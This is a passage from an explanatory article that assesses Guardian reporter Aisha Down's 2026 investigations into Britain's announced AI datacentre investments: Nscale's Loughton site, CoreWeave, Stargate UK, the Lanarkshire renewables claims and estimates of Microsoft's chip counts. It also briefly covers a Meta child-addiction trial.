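The Guardian's best-known chatbot stories are about more serious harms than wrong information, and other reporters wrote them. Robert Booth covered the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, and Anna Betts covered the later suicide lawsuits. Anna Moore wrote about users with delusions, and Jason Wilson about Grok's sexualised images. There is no known article by Down on suicide, delusions or companion chatbots, and *Aisha Down* lists none for June to August 2026.

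Her confirmed report on harm to children is about social media. In August 2026, she covered the start of a trial in Oakland, California, in which 29 US states accuse Meta of deliberately designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and of targeting children. The case is about recommender algorithms, which choose the posts each user sees, and other features that keep people on the apps. A ruling against Meta would not settle who is responsible for a chatbot's words, because a chatbot writes its own replies, while a recommender selects from other people's posts.

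The states are seeking up to $200bn from Meta. According to the summary in *Aisha Down*, experts thought the most extreme estimates unlikely and doubted that regulators wanted to destroy the company. Changing its algorithms could also cost Meta money, because people who spend less time on the apps see fewer advertisements. Earlier verdicts held Meta liable for harm to young users and for child sexual exploitation. Meta denies the states' allegations and calls their financial demands disproportionate. At the time of Down's report, the trial had just begun, and neither liability nor any payment had been decided.

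## Checking Britain's announced AI investments

In March 2026, Down investigated the billions of pounds that companies had promised to spend on AI in Britain. According to a second-hand account in Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the Guardian found the datacentre industry "riddled" with phantom investments, meaning announced investments whose money, contract, site or jobs nobody can find. For example, Nscale, a London company, had promised to build a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, but the Guardian reported that the site was still a scaffolding yard.

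Outsiders can check more of this story than of Anthropic's espionage report, because planning files and parliamentary answers are public.

### What Nscale and CoreWeave sell

Nscale and its larger American rival CoreWeave fill datacentres with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, and rent out the computing power. Nscale charges per GPU-hour or by use of its platform, according to its entry in the Digital Marketplace, a catalogue for public-sector buyers. A customer might be a start-up that needs a few chips for a week, or a company like Microsoft that takes most of a site for years and resells the computing to its own customers.

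A company like CoreWeave can build a datacentre, rent space in someone else's or supply only the chips, and a single announcement can mix all three. CoreWeave has announced £2.5bn of investment in Britain. When an MP asked how many new datacentres the money had paid for, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave no number. In his answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *CoreWeave* (2026), he listed £1bn for a European headquarters, new jobs and computing equipment in two datacentres in Crawley and London Docklands. The other £1.5bn is for Lanarkshire in Scotland, where CoreWeave will install chips on the campus of another company, DataVita. An MP also asked whether CoreWeave's money was for construction, equipment or leased space. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government does not publish "commercially sensitive details" of that kind.

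The split between construction and AI chips affects what Britain gets for the money. Construction employs people locally and leaves a building that can last for decades. AI chips are imported, so a large share of the money spent on them leaves the country, and they lose much of their value within a few years.

### The money

Nscale's original pledge was less specific than some later reports suggest. In January 2025, Nscale (2025) announced "plans to invest $2.5 billion" (about £2bn) in British datacentres over three years, covering Loughton and several modular datacentres. Construction of the modular ones was due to start later that year. By October 2026, Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, gave £2bn as the sum pledged for Loughton alone. The cost may have risen, or reporters may have attributed the whole sum to the best-known site.

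Figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, imply an average cost of about £9.5m per megawatt for a large datacentre project. At that rate, the 50 megawatts planned for Loughton would cost £475m, less than a quarter of £2bn. If Ofgem's average leaves out the computers, chips could account for most of the difference.

Totals can also count the same equipment twice. Microsoft promised to invest $30bn in Britain between 2025 and 2028. It had set aside part of this for the Loughton supercomputer, according to a BBC report that Ingham cites, so its pledge and Nscale's may include some of the same chips.

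The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rejected the Guardian's findings and said the AI sector had "attracted more than £100bn in private investment" since the government took office. But Narayan made a much weaker claim when an MP asked whether the department audits the commitments in its press announcements. He described the £100bn as the amount that firms "have pledged to invest", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department had already told the Guardian it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

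A member of the House of Lords asked what processes existed to verify such claims. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in April, named none, according to Parallel Parliament's record. She said most of the large projects had press releases on the government's website, but those releases contain the claims that need checking.

Most of the announced investment is private, so taxpayers don't lose £2bn if Nscale never builds at Loughton. They are more likely to lose out when ministers, councils and electricity companies plan around projects that never arrive. Patrick Sullivan, who runs the think tank Parliament Street, partly missed this point when he told Capacity that there should be a public inquiry into how the money "was allocated" and suggested that it was wasteful spending.

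### The contract

The government announced in January 2025 that Nscale had signed a contract to build the Loughton datacentre by 2026. In its own announcement that day, Nscale mentioned the purchase of the site but no building contract. Capacity reports that the department has since acknowledged that no contract was in place for the $2.5bn investment.

On 10 March 2026, an MP asked whether anyone had signed a formal contract with Nscale for the construction. Narayan replied that this was for "the lead private sector investor to confirm", according to Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026). Parallel Parliament also records him giving the same answer, word for word, when asked what checks the department had made before announcing Nscale's investment. Nscale may have a private contract with a builder that the government has never seen, in which case the government had no good basis for announcing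 the investment.

This is the investigation's strongest finding because a company's statement that it has signed a contract is either true or false when it is made, whereas it can miss a target for reasons nobody foresaw.

### The site

Planning records support the Guardian's description of Loughton. A week after the story, Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 16 March 2026* (2026) still listed the address as "Alandale Scaffolding". Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* also described a working scaffolding yard, and said the datacentre had received outline planning approval in 2024, which allows a development in principle but leaves many details to be approved later.

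Nscale now needed permission for a bigger building. The new plans raised its height and capacity by 50% and its volume by 55%. Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands* puts the enlarged datacentre at 50 megawatts, which implies about 33 megawatts in the earlier plans. But Nscale had already described the site as "equipped to support 50MW" in January 2025, so it seems to have been advertising a larger datacentre than the one in the approved plans.

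The town council objected to the enlargement and wanted independently verified evidence that the datacentre would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs, and reassurance about water, noise and wildlife. But the town council only advises on planning, and Epping Forest District Council approved the larger scheme. According to Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 20 July 2026* (2026), the developer was by then seeking approval of its plans for archaeology and security. Opponents had collected more than 2,000 signatures and won the support of the local MP, Neil Hudson.

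Given these records, "phantom" is too strong a word for Loughton as a whole. Someone was paying for designs and planning applications, and the project moved forward after the Guardian's story. But the timetable was unrealistic. Nscale had promised a working datacentre by the end of 2026, and in July it was still settling conditions that developers often have to meet before they start digging.

### The jobs

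Nscale said Loughton would create 500 jobs during construction and 250 to run the site. The 250 figure is a better measure of the lasting benefit, since the construction jobs end when the site is built.

Government figures often combine the two kinds of job. When an MP asked how many jobs CoreWeave's investment would create, Narayan gave a projection for all the AI growth zones together, according to Parallel Parliament. He expected more than 15,000 jobs in construction, permanent operations and the supply chain by the early 2030s. The government promised more than 3,400 jobs for the Lanarkshire zone. Public Sector Executive reports that around 800 of these would be "high-paying AI and digital jobs", including the permanent datacentre staff.

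The environmental think tank Verdant estimated that all the datacentres now planned in Britain would directly employ about 10,400 people, Eastern Eye reports. The industry body techUK had said the sector could support more than 40,000 additional jobs by 2035. The estimates can both be right, because a job that a datacentre "supports" may be at a builder or a supplier. The lower figure is more relevant to a town that hopes for jobs inside the datacentre.

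### Intentions, delays and the grid

The government's main defence was that large AI projects "are complex and take time to deliver", as Narayan told the MP who asked about CoreWeave. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the scaffolding yard, because an empty site a year after an announcement doesn't prove that the stated intention was false. The defence is less convincing when the announcement included a completion date, and it doesn't excuse the claim about the contract.

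Later events at Loughton give both sides some support. The site was due to get its electricity supply by the end of 2026. In July, The Next Web reported that Nscale could not get the power to switch the datacentre on, and argued that the problem was "not really Nscale's. It is Britain's" (quoted in Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays*, 2026). In October, the Telegraph reported that the connection would not come until the 2030s, and the BBC reported that Microsoft had ended its involvement.

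Microsoft declined to comment. The lack of power is an obvious reason for its withdrawal, but neither company has confirmed it. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), Microsoft was the project's only publicly announced customer. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power, possibly including on-site generation.

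A project's money, contract, site and jobs are worth checking, but those checks would not have revealed the problem with the grid. A project can have funding, planning permission and a customer and still be useless without a grid connection. The town council's question about electricity in March was more relevant to this problem than most of the debate over phantom investments.

Nscale's accounts also show that most of its business lies in the future. In September 2026, it disclosed customer agreements worth $103.4bn over their full terms, of which $2.6bn, about 2.5%, was active. It lost $1bn in the first half of the year on revenue of $140.6m. Its agreements with Microsoft are worth $44bn and run until 2033, and the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Nscale is a real business with large customers, but it needs years of successful construction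 to earn the full value of its agreements.

Ofgem has proposed charging large datacentres a refundable fee to deter developers from holding places in the queue for grid connections with projects they may never build, which delays others. Between November 2024 and June 2025, demand in the queue rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, and datacentres accounted for at least 80. A developer would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer, or about £12m to £36m for a 50-megawatt site. It would get the money back once the site was connected and lose it if it left the queue early. Paying the fee would be better evidence of a company's commitment than a press release, though it would not speed up the connection.

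### Stargate UK

Nscale's second large British project was Stargate UK, a plan with OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia to run OpenAI's models in Britain. The companies announced it in September 2025, on the same day as Microsoft's commitment to Loughton. One planned site was Cobalt Park in the North East growth zone.

Nscale described the package as an "overall commitment of up to 58,640" Nvidia GPUs: 23,040 for Microsoft at Loughton, 31,000 for Stargate UK and 4,600 for Nvidia's own cloud service. Stargate UK accounted for more than half of the total, but OpenAI had agreed only to "explore offtake" (consider buying the computing the chips provide) of up to 8,000 chips, with the "potential" to reach 31,000 over time.

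By April 2026, OpenAI had paused the project. When an MP asked how the government would prevent further withdrawals, Narayan replied that investment decisions were for private companies and that the government was still working with OpenAI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). Asked whether Nscale would still invest in the North East, he said talks with individual companies were commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament. With Stargate paused and Microsoft gone from Loughton, only the 4,600 chips for Nvidia's service, 8% of the total, have no publicly known setback.

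Down returned to Stargate in July with a story about OpenAI's "apparent failure" to visit Cobalt Park. *Aisha Down* attributes parts of the story to documents released under Freedom of Information law, which lets anyone request records from public bodies. Such records can show what a council or ministry knew and whom it met, but they are weaker evidence that something never happened, because a company can send consultants or study a site from plans without leaving a trace in a council's files. The word "apparent" in the headline is therefore important. The wording of Nscale's own announcement, which was public from the first day, is better evidence that OpenAI's commitment was weak.

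### Lanarkshire's wind and sun

In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government described the Lanarkshire growth zone as a 9,000-acre site "drawing on on-site renewable energy to power up to 500MW of compute". It also promised £8.2bn of private investment and £540m for the local community over 15 years. In July, Down reported that the project had "no prospect" of meeting its renewables promise. According to the summary in *Aisha Down*, one of her reasons was that the planning applications covered far less land than the solar and wind farms would need.

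A rough calculation from the government's figures shows how hard the promise would be to keep. The site's 9,000 acres are about 36 square kilometres. Whitelee, a large wind farm near Glasgow, has 539 megawatts of turbines on about 55 square kilometres. The same spacing would put about 360 megawatts on the Lanarkshire site. Because the wind often drops, onshore wind farms in Britain produce a little over a quarter of their maximum on average. The turbines would therefore average about 95 megawatts over a year.

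Solar panels would add more. A British solar farm takes up roughly two to four acres per megawatt. At three acres per megawatt, panels across the whole site would have a maximum output of 3,000 megawatts. But solar panels in Britain average only about a tenth of their maximum output, which would be about 300 megawatts here, and probably less in Scotland.

Wind and solar together would average about 395 megawatts, while the computers could draw 500. That estimate assumes panels and turbines on every acre, leaving no room for the datacentres. Packing the panels as tightly as two acres per megawatt would raise the average to just over 500, but wind and solar would still produce almost nothing on a calm winter night, so the campus would need a grid connection, generators or an enormous amount of storage.

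The government could defend its promise by pointing to the wording. "Drawing on" renewable energy could mean taking only part of the supply from the site, and "up to 500MW" sets no minimum. DataVita can easily meet a promise that on-site wind and solar will provide some of the power, but if the promise is that they will provide all of it, Down's headline looks right.

### Counting Microsoft's chips

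Down's August 2026 comparison of Microsoft's installed AI chips with its announced capacity depends on an estimate. Companies publicise their power capacity more readily than their chip counts, so analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the power capacity by the power each chip needs.

For example, Nscale planned to run 23,040 chips on 50 megawatts at Loughton, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the cooling, networking and other equipment. At that rate, the 45,000 chips Nscale had advertised in January 2025 would have needed about 98 megawatts. Nscale must therefore have based the 45,000 figure on the site's planned expansion to 90 megawatts and slightly less power per chip.

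The same division is much less reliable for a company with hundreds of datacentres of different ages. The table shows how the estimate changes for an imaginary company that announces 5 gigawatts of capacity.

| Assumption | Estimated AI chips |
|---|---|
| All the power runs new chips at Loughton's rate | 2.3 million |
| All the power runs older chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each | 3.6 million |
| Half the power runs ordinary cloud services, the rest new chips | 1.2 million |
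| A fifth of the capacity isn't working yet, the rest runs new chips | 1.8 million |

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, though the announced capacity is the same in every row. An analyst who assumes that all of Microsoft's power runs AI will expect far too many chips, because the company also uses its datacentres for email, file storage and other companies' websites. A count of installed chips would also miss any still in storage. Because Microsoft and OpenAI are partners, both may include some of the same power or chips in their totals.

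A real gap could have two causes. Microsoft might have working datacentres but too few chips to fill them, as the headline of Down's article suggests, or it might have enough chips but too few buildings with electricity. Loughton is an example of the second problem, because any total of announced capacity that included it would have counted 50 megawatts that the grid can't supply before the 2030s.

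Microsoft disputed the Guardian's calculations but, according to the summary in *Aisha Down*, did not identify specific errors. Its objection could well be right, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. To show this, Microsoft would have to publish how much of its capacity is switched on and how much of that runs AI.
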